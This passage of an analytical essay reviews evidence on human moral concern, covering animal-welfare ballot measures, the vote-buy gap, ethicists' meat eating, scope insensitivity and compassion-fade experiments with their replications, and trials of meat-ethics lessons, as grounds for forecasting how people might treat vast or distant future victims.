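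The Denver result is a useful check on the surveys. Denver is far more liberal than the United States as a whole, yet support for the ban there was well below the 47% that pollsters found nationally. Some people who care about animals may have voted no because closing one plant would only have moved the slaughter elsewhere. Even so, a national ban would hardly have come close to passing.

### Attempts in Congress to override the state laws

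Congress can override a state law that voters have approved. The Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12 in 2023, but the pork industry has also sought help from Congress, usually through the farm bill, a large package of agricultural and food-aid policy that is supposed to be renewed every five years. According to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*, lawmakers from both parties opposed attempts to override state animal protection laws in the previous two farm bills.

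The latest attempt began in 2025, when Representative Ashley Hinson introduced the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from applying such standards to meat from other states. According to the campaign page *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*, a nearly identical provision then went into the House farm bill. The House passed that bill on 30 April 2026, but the Senate's version left the provision out (Moynihan, 2026, *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*).

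The provision was still in dispute in early December. The chair of the House Agriculture Committee, G.T. Thompson, insisted on some version of it, but a group of fellow Republicans warned that it could stop the whole bill from passing (SEJ's *House Republicans Say Save Our Bacon Push Could Tank Farm Bill Talks* (2026)). Committee leaders from both chambers released an agreed text on 6 December, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers agree on farm bill text, urge legislation to be advanced* (2026). *Major victory*, by the campaign group Humane World for Animals, declares the Save Our Bacon Act defeated. But Congress had not yet passed the bill when Higham described the agreement on 7 December in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (2026).

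More than 7.5 million Californians voted for Proposition 12, but most of them probably don't follow farm bill negotiations, and pork producers have a strong reason to. Some producers, though, now have a reason to defend the law. Moynihan interviewed Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who earns about 5% more for the animals he sells in California and would lose that premium if Congress overrode the law. A welfare standard may last longer once some producers profit from it.

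### Why people vote for eggs they do not buy

In 2008 about 63% of California voters backed a measure against small cages for hens, although 90 to 95% of the eggs Californians bought came from caged hens, according to the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk. Economists call this the vote-buy gap. Lusk says his colleague Glynn Tonsor described the result as an unfunded mandate, because voters required farmers to use methods that shoppers had not been willing to pay for.

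One possible explanation is that the voters and the shoppers were different people. Norwood (2012) raised this possibility in *The private provision of animal‐friendly eggs and pork*, since people who vote in referendums may differ in age, income and outlook from those who buy most of the eggs. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, therefore tested for the gap in a laboratory, with real food and money. Participants chose from a set of snacks, some of which contained eggs from caged hens, and then voted on whether to ban those snacks. The gap appeared even though the same people chose and voted, so a difference between voters and shoppers cannot be the whole explanation.

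The unflattering interpretation is that people are hypocrites who enjoy voting for kindness but will not pay for it. A single vote almost never decides a referendum, so a voter can feel virtuous with almost no risk that her vote will raise her grocery bill, whereas at the shop she pays the whole price difference herself.

The kinder interpretation is that voters want everyone to be bound together. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, model buying eggs as a private decision and voting as a decision about a public good, and test the model with Californian voting and purchase data. The logic is the same as with moral public goods. A shopper might rank the possible outcomes like this, from best to worst:

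1. Everyone else buys cage-free eggs and she buys cheap ones.
2. Everyone buys cage-free eggs.
3. Everyone buys eggs from caged hens.
4. She alone buys cage-free eggs.

A shopper can buy caged eggs and vote to ban them without contradicting herself or changing her mind. She always does better with the cheaper eggs in the shop because she can't affect what others buy. When she votes, she compares everyone buying cage-free eggs with everyone buying caged ones, and she prefers the first.

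California's later history gives this interpretation some support. The 2008 law took effect in 2015, and egg prices went up. Californians had several years' experience of the costs by 2018, when they passed a stricter law by about the same margin. If they had voted for the first law only to feel good, support might have fallen by then.

But a sincere vote for a cage-free law does not imply much concern for hens. Suppose that cage-free eggs cost an extra $1 a dozen, that each of 40 million Californians eats 20 dozen a year, and that one hen lays about that many. Buying cage-free eggs costs a shopper $20 a year and keeps one hen out of a cage. A statewide law costs her the same $20 and keeps 40 million hens out of cages. If she values each hen equally, she should vote for the law as long as keeping one hen out of a cage is worth more to her than a twenty-thousandth of a cent ($20 divided by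 40 million). Under the collective interpretation, she is not a hypocrite, but she may care only very slightly about hens.

Weak concern of this kind would be enough to prevent some harms in a human-directed future if people could make binding collective decisions and each person had to give up only a little. It would help much less against a practice that most voters enjoyed or depended on.

### Whether ethics professors behave better

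If the ignorance explanation is right, people who think about morality for a living should behave better than others. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a 2014 study. They surveyed nearly 600 American professors, comparing ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They asked about eating meat, giving to charity, voting, donating blood and organs, and keeping in touch with one's mother, among other things. They also checked some answers against records, and sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students to see who would reply.

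Ethicists had stricter opinions on several issues but did not behave noticeably better overall. The contrast is clearest for meat:

| Group | Thought regularly eating mammals was morally bad | Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other fields | 19% | 45% |

Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but only 8 percentage points less likely to have eaten mammal meat recently. With samples of this size, ethicists could plausibly be anywhere from 18 points less likely to 2 points more likely to have eaten it. The study therefore can't rule out a modest effect of ethical reflection, but an effect as large as the difference in opinion looks very unlikely.

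The ignorance explanation does not easily account for this. Most ethicists know the arguments about animals, and many accept them, yet plenty still eat meat. But professors choose their specialities, and someone might choose ethics because he enjoys argument, so the study does not measure how learning ethics affects a person. In at least one experiment, ethics teaching did change what students bought. The ethicists who ate beef also may not have been acting against their own beliefs, since 40% of ethicists did not think eating it was bad.

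Schwitzgebel has suggested that people aim to be about as good as those around them, rather than good by an absolute standard. An ethicist who decides that eating meat is wrong, but sees respected colleagues doing it, may conclude that it is no worse than average behaviour. If Schwitzgebel is right, private reflection will accomplish little until enough people change at once, which is another reason collective decisions could produce better conduct than individual ones.

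### How eating meat affects views of animals

Most people like animals and dislike hurting them, but eat them anyway. Psychologists call this the meat paradox. People can ease the discomfort by giving up meat or by thinking less of the animals.

Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian tested the second possibility in 2010. They gave 108 participants either dried beef or nuts, supposedly as part of a study of food preferences. The participants then picked out the animals they felt obliged to show moral concern for, and rated how much moral concern a cow deserved. Those who had eaten beef chose fewer animals and gave the cow lower moral standing. The researchers assigned the food at random, so the difference can't be due to meat-eaters having thought less of cows to begin with.

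The experiment was small and measured opinions only minutes after a snack, so it deserves limited weight by itself. In a later study by the same researchers and a colleague, people who expected to eat meat shortly attributed less of a mind to the animal it came from. Together these results suggest that people adjust their views of animals to fit what they are eating. Slaveholders' convenient beliefs about the people they enslaved may have had a similar origin.

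Stated values therefore depend partly on conduct. A survey of people who eat meat every day may understate the concern they would have if they didn't. This is moderately encouraging, since a technology that replaced meat might improve people's attitudes as well as their diets. But if people came to depend on a new kind of victim, such as digital minds that do their work, they could also gradually persuade themselves that those victims do not matter.

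### Revealed and endorsed preferences

The pessimistic argument assumes that conduct reveals what people value. Economists have a precise version of this idea, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. If someone chooses A when she could have had B, she has a revealed preference for A over B. The method is appealing because choices are observable and people bear the consequences of their mistakes. On this view, a man who says he hates factory farming but buys its products every week prefers cheap meat to animal welfare.

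An endorsed preference is one that a person stands by on reflection. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed people who want one thing but want to want another, like an addict who craves a drug and wishes he did not. It would be odd to say the craving alone shows what the addict values. The economist John Harsanyi similarly distinguished people's actual preferences from the "true" ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned with the greatest possible care. Settled values are close to Harsanyi's true preferences, but they also assume that people have ample resources.

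The evidence on animals looks much worse for humanity if people are judged by what they buy (their revealed preferences) than by the values they endorse. Nearly everyone pays for intensive farming, including many of the professors who condemn it. Judged by their endorsed preferences, the same people morally object to one of the worst things humanity does, but habit, cost and other people's behaviour keep them from acting on that objection.

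Neither revealed nor endorsed preferences are a satisfactory standard on their own. Revealed preferences depend on which options were available. Voting is also behaviour, so an economist who relies only on behaviour still has to explain why Californians revealed one preference at the polls and another in the shops. The obvious explanation is that they were choosing between different things, so their purchases alone never revealed their whole attitude to hens. Endorsed preferences are unreliable because people can say they endorse almost anything without having to act on it. Support for banning slaughterhouses, for example, shrank when the question mentioned giving up meat. People can also reflect on their values and still endorse bad ones.

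A forecast depends more on which preferences will determine what happens than on which are the real ones. If private owners divide up space and each uses his share as he likes, outcomes will resemble what people buy, and their weak concern for distant victims will have little effect. If people agree on basic rules before the division, outcomes will look more like how they vote in referendums. The Californian votes suggest that those rules might forbid some cruelties that most people would otherwise pay for, while the votes in Switzerland, Denver and Sonoma suggest that the rules would still allow many practices that voters or their neighbours depend on.

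## Experiments on concern for many and distant victims

Since the 1980s, psychologists and economists have tested how much people's concern grows with the number of victims. A Californian who votes to pay $20 a year to keep 40 million hens out of cages may care a little about each hen, or she may not be thinking about the number and would pay the same $20 for four million. If concern hardly grows with the number of victims, people who are kind to anyone they meet may still do very little to reduce suffering or promote happiness on the scale of galaxies.

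Psychic numbing is the weakening of feeling for each victim as the number of victims grows. Scope insensitivity is valuing help for many victims little or no more than help for a few. Numbing is about emotion and scope insensitivity is about what people choose or pay, so either can occur without the other. A health official may feel nothing for the 10,000 patients in a budget table and still budget a hundred times as much for them as for a group of 100. A donor may find a large famine far more upsetting than a small one, yet send $50 to each because that is what she usually gives.

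Suppose the value someone places on helping n victims is proportional to n^a. If a is 1, each victim counts equally, and ten times as many victims justify ten times the spending. If a is between 0 and 1, the value rises more slowly than the number of victims, and if a is 0, the number makes no difference. If a is negative, people do less for many victims than for a few, which psychologists call compassion fade.

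The psychologist Paul Slovic popularized numbing as an explanation for the world's failure to stop mass killing. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) argues that insensitivity to suffering doesn't explain why people ignore genocide, since they make extraordinary efforts to rescue one person in distress. If he is right, part of humanity's record reflects feelings that don't grow with the number of victims, rather than a lack of good will.

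### Paying to save birds

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, economists argued over whether courts could use surveys to put a price on the damage. The method, called contingent valuation, asks people what they would pay for something that isn't sold in a market. William Desvousges and colleagues, with funding from Exxon, tested it on shoppers in two malls in Georgia. The researchers told the shoppers that migrating waterfowl were dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil, and asked how much they would pay for nets to keep the birds out. Some read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

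These answers give the exponent a in the formula a value of about 0.02. Shoppers offered 4 cents a bird in the smallest case and less than a twentieth of a cent in the largest. If that exponent held at any scale, a trillion times as many birds would raise the payment by less than 80%.

Critics objected that the questionnaire also described the deaths as a share of all the birds: much less than 1%, less than 1%, and about 2%. Shoppers who paid attention to the percentages would therefore have seen nearly the same problem in each version. Critics also pointed out that shoppers filled in the forms by themselves in a mall, where few people think hard about such questions. A third objection was that household budgets are limited, and anyone who offers $80 for 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 for 200,000 to be consistent. Budgets explain why people did not offer a hundred times as much, but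 not why they did not offer twice as much, which they could easily have afforded.

The economist Richard Carson thought the bird study was unrepresentative. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Carson (1997) traces the charge of insensitivity to a graph that Daniel Kahneman presented in 1986, on what people would pay to clean up lakes in Ontario. Carson counts more than 30 tests that offered different amounts of a good to separate groups of people, contrary to the claim that hardly anyone had tested for insensitivity properly. Most found that people would pay more for larger amounts. Two large surveys that used face-to-face interviews and many pictures found especially clear evidence against insensitivity.

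These tests usually check only whether a difference is too large to be due to chance. If people offered $50 to save 1,000 animals and $60 to save 100,000, a big enough survey would count them as sensitive to scale, though the exponent *a* would be only 0.04. In 1993 a panel advising the American government asked for "adequate" responsiveness but did not settle how much was adequate. Desvousges and two co-authors argued in 2012 that almost no past survey had collected enough data to show adequate responsiveness. They also criticised a survey by David Chapman and others, and Chapman, Bishop and colleagues replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016). Carson's evidence is good enough to reject the idea that people never respond to numbers, but not to show that they respond in proportion.

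### One named child and millions of hungry people

The identified victim effect is the tendency to give more to a specific person than to anonymous or statistical victims. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl from Mali. The other gave facts, such as that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. People who got the letter about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, and those who got the facts gave $1.17.

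The half of participants who first read a short explanation of the effect gave an average of $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to the statistical victims. Learning about the inconsistency therefore removed it by reducing gifts to Rokia rather than increasing gifts to the millions. In another experiment with 159 people, the average gift was $2.38 when the letter told only Rokia's story and $1.43 when it also included the statistics. Working through arithmetic problems beforehand also reduced gifts to Rokia, but made no significant difference to gifts to the statistical victims.

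If these results held up, they would count against the expectation that reflection improves human conduct. But Small and colleagues suggested that careful thought might increase generosity where sympathy is weak to begin with, as it often is towards foreigners.

The results have not held up well. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated two of the experiments online in 2023, with about a thousand people and hypothetical donations, and found no identified victim effect to correct. In their replication, identifying the victim explained at most about 0.3% of the variation in giving, compared with 6% in the first of the original experiments. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only attempt and classes it as failed.

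Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, pooled 41 results and found a correlation of only 0.05. At that size, a person who reads about an identified victim gives more than a person who reads about an anonymous one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was most reliable under special conditions, such as an appeal for money with a photograph of a child in poverty. When Maier and his colleagues reanalysed the same results to allow for unpublished failures, the correlation shrank to 0.002.

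### When a second child joins the first

Compassion fade is a more troubling claim because it implies that adding victims can reduce the total help they receive. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues reported that the effect begins with the second child. They showed Swedish students the names and photographs of one or more needy children and asked for donations, of up to 70 Swedish crowns in most experiments.

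| Experiment | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical gifts, 208 students | 37.7 | 26.3 | – |
| Real gifts, 168 students | 24.5 | 21.5 | – |
| Real gifts, 107 students who each saw every group size | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Hypothetical gifts, unrelated children | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Hypothetical gifts, the same children as a family | – | 32.9 | 32.1 |

The averages fall steadily when the children are unrelated, but some of the evidence is thin. The difference of 3 crowns in the first experiment with real money passed the usual threshold for significance only because Västfjäll and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction. On a two-sided test, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The experiment with the family had only 131 students, about 26 in each of five groups.

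*Helping one or helping many?* (Butts et al., 2019), a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, gives the claim more support. It found that people intended to help less, and gave less help, when the group of victims was larger. But a meta-analysis can exaggerate an effect if researchers tend to publish only the experiments that found it, and the results of larger experiments since then contradict this finding.

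One of them repeated a 2005 study in which Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked Israeli students to help pay for the treatment of one sick child or a group of eight. A single identified child had attracted the most help. Among 1,835 Americans who answered the same kind of question online, neither the number of children nor their names and photographs made a detectable difference. The Americans could offer at most $5, and many offered the full amount, which may have hidden some real differences. Their gifts were also hypothetical, but that is unlikely to explain the missing effect, since the gap in the Swedish experiments was nearly four times as large with hypothetical gifts as with real ones.

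These failures are only partly reassuring about human concern. The Americans gave about as much to eight children as to one, although eight lives were at stake and the treatment would cost the same. In the formula, a was close to zero instead of below it. The evidence that concern shrinks as numbers grow is now weak, but the replications have strengthened the evidence that it grows far too slowly.

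### Why concern might not keep pace with numbers

One explanation is that sympathy depends on attention. A reader who sees one child can picture her clearly, and the picture produces sympathy, which prompts a gift. With eight children, the reader's attention is divided and each child leaves a weaker impression, and eight million children cannot be pictured at all. In Dickert and Slovic (2009), *Attentional mechanisms in the generation of sympathy*, people felt more sympathy for a child while looking at the child than when answering from memory, and less when other children were in view.

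Västfjäll and colleagues found signs of the same process in students' faces. Electrodes on the cheek muscle used for smiling recorded the most activity for one child, and that activity predicted donations, while activity in a frowning muscle did not. The family in the table also fits this account, because a reader can picture a family as a single thing. *More for the many* (Smith, Faro and Burson, 2013) reports similar results for children in a family and for endangered animals that appear to move in unison.

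Attention to individuals can also distort decisions about who will die. Västfjäll and colleagues asked 559 students in Oregon to choose between two plans for dealing with a train leaking chemicals. Under the first, either 40 or 60 people would die, with equal probability. The second carried an even chance of 150 deaths or none, and about half the students chose it. When the better outcome of the second plan was instead the death of one engineer, identified by name and portrait, 34% chose it, although the expected number of deaths had risen only from 75 to 75.5. The portrait may not explain the whole shift, because the students may also have been attached to zero deaths.

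A different explanation is that people respond to the proportion of victims saved, so a gift seems less worthwhile when many others remain in need. Feeding one hungry child out of three million barely reduces the problem, though that child benefits as much as if no other child were hungry. In an example from the forum post *Scope insensitivity*, a programme that would save 4,500 refugees won much more support when their camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000.

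The studies disagree about how much the expected impact of helping matters. Butts and colleagues found that larger groups made people expect less impact and less pleasure from helping, and that both expectations reduced help. Concern for the victims explained much less. In the Swedish study with hypothetical gifts, students thought their money was more likely to make a difference to one child than to two, but this did not explain the smaller gifts. By contrast, the John Templeton Foundation's *The paradox of our collapsing compassion* describes work by Daniel Lim and David DeSteno in which compassion fade disappeared once people believed that their actions would make a tangible difference.

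An experiment with 1,600 online participants suggests that people can become less willing to give alone while still supporting collective action. Half of the players in each group received $3.50 and the others received 10 cents. A rich player's gift was split equally among all the poor players, so a dollar gave each of them 50 cents in a group of four but only one cent in a group of 200. Rich players were less willing to give in larger groups, but their support for policies that redistributed money did not fall. This matches the behavior of the voters who buy caged eggs but vote to ban them. The feeling that a gift is a drop in the ocean may discourage people from giving alone even if they still want the result.

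The third proposal is that people deliberately damp their feelings. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne argued in 2011 that someone who sees many victims expects helping to take money and cause distress, and so suppresses sympathy before it becomes strong enough to act on. If that is right, compassion should fall as the number of victims rises mainly when people think they will have to help. Cameron and Payne showed 120 people either one child or eight children from Darfur, and told half of them that they would later report how much they would donate. People who expected this question felt more compassion for one child than for eight, while the rest felt more for the eight.

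Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,177 people and could not reproduce the pattern. Participants felt somewhat more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they were told they would be asked to donate, but did not offer significantly more money. The test had a flaw that may also have affected the original. Only about 67% of the participants who were told about the donation question expected it, and nearly 59% of those who were not told expected it anyway, because pictures of starving children usually come with an appeal. Hagman and colleagues, who include Slovic and Västfjäll, take the result as a reason to doubt that people deliberately damp their compassion. The result gives little support to the limited-attention account either, since that account also predicts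 more feeling for one child than for eight.

If people had far more resources, they would have less reason to dampen their feelings, because a request for money would no longer threaten them. The sense that their help is only a drop in the ocean would also weaken, and would vanish for anyone rich enough to feed all three million children. Attention would still be limited, since a trillionaire cannot picture a million faces any better than a student can. Advisers, including AI advisers if they do not share the bias, could do the arithmetic, but someone who gives for the pleasure of helping may see no reason to act on the results.

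### Distance in space, time and group

Victims in the far future or on other worlds would be distant as well as numerous. In his drowning child argument, Peter Singer assumed that distance makes no moral difference, and ordinary people seem to agree with him more than their donations suggest. People who are far away also tend to be foreign, known only through reports, and hard to help. In five experiments published in 2013, Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann held these factors constant and found that physical distance did not change how strongly people felt obliged to help.

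The effect of social distance is harder to dismiss, since it appeared in the online study of sick children, where the number of lives had no effect. The study described some of the children as American and others as Russian. Its American participants offered less to the Russian children, felt less distress about them and felt less responsible for them. The difference was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen participant asked to help American children would offer more than one asked to help Russian children about 57% of the time.

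Species may matter in a similar way. Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013), in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, found that compassion faded for non-human victims too, but only among people who were not environmentalists. Perhaps making a cause part of their identity frees people from needing a picture of a single victim to feel concern, or perhaps people whose concern already grew with the number of victims became environmentalists. Digital minds would be more distant from most people than Russians or wild animals are, and hardly anyone yet sees helping them as part of their identity.

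There is less evidence about distance in time. In a 2025 Ipsos poll, only 13% of respondents disagreed with the statement that if people like them did not act now on climate change, they would be failing future generations. But agreeing required no sacrifice, and Ipsos did not ask whether a trillion future people matter more than a billion. A meta-analysis of 235 effects found that charitable and similar appeals worked better when they were socially and spatially close, but not when close in time. People's concern may depend more on who the victims are than on when they live.

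### Seeing small and large numbers together

In most of these experiments each person saw only one number, and it is hard to tell whether 20,000 birds is a lot without something to compare it with. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed this with two music dictionaries, one in perfect condition and the other with a torn cover but twice as many entries. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the undamaged one offered more, since people could judge a cover but not a number of entries. People who saw both offered more for the one with more entries.

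The same thing happens with victims. Hsee and colleagues found that people who considered only one rescue would give about the same whether it saved 100 polar bears or 200, while people who compared the two rescues would give twice as much for 200. Seeing both numbers was enough to raise a in the formula from about 0 to 1.

In three online experiments reported in *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving* (Garinther, Arrow and Razavi, 2021), 1,348 people responded to several appeals and favoured the larger groups. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects* (Erlandsson, 2021) tested the identified victim effect and six other influences on helping in ten studies with 9,187 people. Letting people compare the options could reverse their preference for a single identified victim. However, the Swedish students who saw one, two and eight children in turn still gave least to the eight, though they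 saw them in separate blocks and may not have compared them directly.

Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, looked for compassion fade outside the laboratory, in more than 60,000 appeals on GoFundMe, a crowdfunding site where visitors see many appeals at once. He counted the people in each appeal's main photograph and compared appeals with similar topics and descriptions. Appeals that showed more people did not raise less money, and in some analyses they raised more. Vuković (2025), in a summary of this work for fundraisers, recommends showing about five or six people. But the number of people in a photograph is often not the number whom the money will help, and popular causes may have more photogenic groups. The study is better evidence against compassion fade than it is evidence that concern grows in proportion to the number of victims.

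Seeing appeals side by side changes how people divide their money more reliably than it changes how much they give. Kogut and Ritov let people give to one child, to a group or to both. The child and the group received similar amounts, but fewer people gave anything and the average gift was smaller than when people saw a single appeal. Donations to Rokia also fell when the statistics appeared beside her photograph, but it is unclear how much weight to give this result because the basic effect did not replicate.

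### Numbing and vast futures

The pessimistic interpretation is that human nature rarely produces concern in proportion to the number of victims. People evolved in small groups, where they never had to care for a million strangers. If people help partly for the pleasure it brings, as Butts and colleagues found, a person may be as content after saving one city as after saving a thousand planets. Greater wealth would make the planets cheaper for her to save, but she would save them only if she wanted to.

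How bad this would be depends on whether happiness or suffering is at stake. Suppose a civilisation's concern has an exponent of 0.5, far higher than in the bird study. It would value a billion flourishing star systems only about 32,000 times as much as one, and might leave most of space empty. Some philosophers would find that reasonable, because they think additional happy lives matter less when there are already very many. The same attitude to suffering is much harder to defend. The millionth prisoner in a torture camp suffers as much as the first, so a ruler who considered a million prisoners scarcely worse than a thousand would be making a terrible mistake.

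The optimistic interpretation is that people already regard numbing as a mistake. Erlandsson's explanation for the reversal is that nearly everyone accepts that helping more victims is better, but few can judge a number on its own. The people who doubled their offer for twice as many bears only needed to see the other number, not to adopt new values. Public bodies can build that comparison into their rules, as Britain's health service does when it compares treatments by the years of healthy life they bring for the money. On this view, numbing fits the ignorance explanation, and people's settled values are better than their donations suggest.

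However, giving the same amount to help one child as to help eight is not always a mistake. Someone who has set aside $5 for charity this week can reasonably give it to whichever appeal comes first, so her gift is weak evidence of how she values lives. She clearly makes a mistake if she has to choose between the appeals and ignores how many children each would help. Comparison helps most with this kind of choice, which a very rich civilisation would face most often because it would have plenty to give and would mainly have to decide where to send it.

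The optimistic interpretation therefore seems stronger for human victims whom someone has already counted than for beings that nobody counts, such as the fish that governments record by weight. The experiments also compared small numbers that people could easily tell apart. Anyone can see that 200 bears are twice as many as 100, but a voter who compares a quadrillion minds with a quintillion may just see two enormous numbers.

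## Trials that removed ignorance or cost

If people buy factory-farmed meat because they have never thought about it, a lesson about it should change what they buy. If price is the obstacle, a substitute that costs the same should also change what they buy. Researchers have tried both, and because they decide who gets the lesson or the substitute, their results are easier to interpret than comparisons between rich and poor countries, or between ethicists and other professors. Most of the relevant trials concern meat because students buy campus meals several times a week and the tills record each purchase, while there is no similar record of how often students are kind.

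### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested whether ordinary philosophy teaching changes what students do outside the classroom. Before the study, Singer and Cokelet, who had taught the ethics of eating meat, expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel, who had found that ethicists behave no better than other professors, expected no detectable difference.

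The trial involved 1,332 students in four large courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat cannot justify the suffering of farmed animals. They discussed it in small classes for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The other students had a similar lesson on giving to charity. The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts for the 495 students who had paid for food with their student cards.

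Contrary to Schwitzgebel's expectation, meat purchases fell among students who had discussed the ethics of eating meat and stayed level among the rest. The drop showed no sign of fading over several weeks. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, so the change seems to have come from many students cutting back a little.

The trial had several weaknesses. All the assistants who taught the classes on meat were vegetarians, and the assignment of students to classes was only partly random. In a second test, with $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, the same number of students in each group (18, or about 10%) bought a vegetarian or vegan meal. But only a third of students used their vouchers, so the test could have missed a difference of several percentage points. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she wanted the effect to be real but could not rule out an unknown confounding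 factor.

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer addressed some of these doubts. They gave 730 students the lesson on meat, showed the film to about half, and used mostly non-vegetarian assistants. For comparison, they collected receipts from 226 students outside the courses. The table shows the share of purchases containing meat, excluding those under $4.99, which were mostly drinks and snacks.

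| Trial and group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, lesson on meat | 52% | 45% |
| First trial, lesson on charity | 52% | 52% |
| Second trial, lesson with film | 51% | 37% |
| Second trial, lesson without film | 50% | 47% |
| Second trial, no lesson | 52% | 53% |

The second trial had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the lesson, and the small drop among those who didn't see the film could easily be due to chance. When cheaper purchases are included, meat fell from 30% to 25% of purchases in that group, which is barely statistically significant. Students whose assistants ate meat cut back about as much as those with vegetarian assistants, so the teacher did not need to be vegetarian.

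The lesson changed opinions more than purchases. In the second trial, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with or without the film. Students who agreed still bought meat in 20% of their later purchases, compared with 26% for those who did not. In the first trial, the correlation between this opinion and buying meat was −0.13, so differences in opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases.

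This is some evidence against the ignorance explanation. If people ate meat mainly because they hadn't thought about animals, students who had thought about them and condemned factory farming should have bought far less meat than other students. Schwitzgebel suspects that arguments influenced students less than the example of classmates and assistants who had given up meat, though Singer and Cokelet give reason a larger role.

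The lesson on charity is closer to what longtermists care about, because it asked students to give up luxuries for distant strangers. It seems to have backfired slightly. On a scale from −3 to +3, students who had read Singer's case for giving scored −0.33 on whether they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries, while students who had discussed meat scored 0.04. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that students may have resented the challenge or realised how much they would have to give up, since Singer counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. The trial did not measure donations. Arguments for charity can work, at least briefly. In a contest that Schwitzgebel ran with the psychologist Fiery Cushman, the winning argument, which Singer co-wrote, raised average gifts by roughly half.

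### Three years of meals after one lecture

Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023), in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, followed students for much longer. They replaced one economics class at a Californian college with a 50-minute talk on how meat contributes to climate change and how eating less of it can improve health. Other classes heard nothing about meat. The researchers then tracked about 103,000 meals that 213 students bought over three years.

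Students who heard the talk reduced the share of their meals containing meat by 5.6 percentage points relative to the other students, from a starting level of about 59%. The reduction was 4.6 points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third. Part of this growth came from a change in which students were in the data, because those in their final year hardly responded to the talk and then graduated. Among the 145 students who stayed for all three years, the reductions were steadier, at 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points. Poultry and fish accounted for most of the fall, so students had not simply swapped beef for chicken.

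Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that in an earlier analysis of the first year, meat fell from about 58% to 54% of meals, then slowly returned to roughly its old level. The longer study finds no such return. It compares the students with a control group on the same dates, which should remove the effects of seasonal changes and new dishes. But the researchers assigned students by class, and there were only ten classes, so one or two unusual ones could have affected the result.

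The talk did not mention animal suffering as a reason to change. The trial is good evidence that information can change a habit for years, but students may have been thinking about their own heart health as much as anyone else's welfare.

A promise to change may wear off sooner than new information. *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge* describes a trial in which French students pledged to eat less meat for a month. They cut back more than a control group during the challenge, but three months later there was no difference, because the control group had also cut back. The pledgers had not gone back to their old diets.

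### The average effect of persuasion

*Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants. It included only trials that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began, which excluded much of the research on intentions and hypothetical menus. The interventions reduced consumption by an average of 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12). If people ate meat at half their meals, a reduction of that size would lower the share by about 3.5 percentage points. Correcting for publication bias lowered the estimate to 0.01 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

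Appeals to animal welfare had the smallest effect of the three main kinds of argument, at 0.03, compared with 0.08 for health and 0.09 for the environment. Trials that targeted only red and processed meat had a much larger effect, at 0.25, but did not record whether people ate more chicken and fish instead. If people did, the number of animals killed may have gone up.

Studies with weaker methods also found larger effects. Adding 22 studies that narrowly failed the entry requirements produced an average effect of 0.20. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab's summary for general readers, reports that 95 of the 112 interventions had no statistically significant effect. But many of the trials were too small to detect a modest change.

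Jan (2025) questions the average in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, criticising the exclusion of small studies and the amount of guessing in coding effect sizes. For example, Green and colleagues entered 0.01 when a paper reported a null result without enough detail to calculate the effect size. That choice would lower the average if some of those effects were larger, but it could not hide a dramatic effect.

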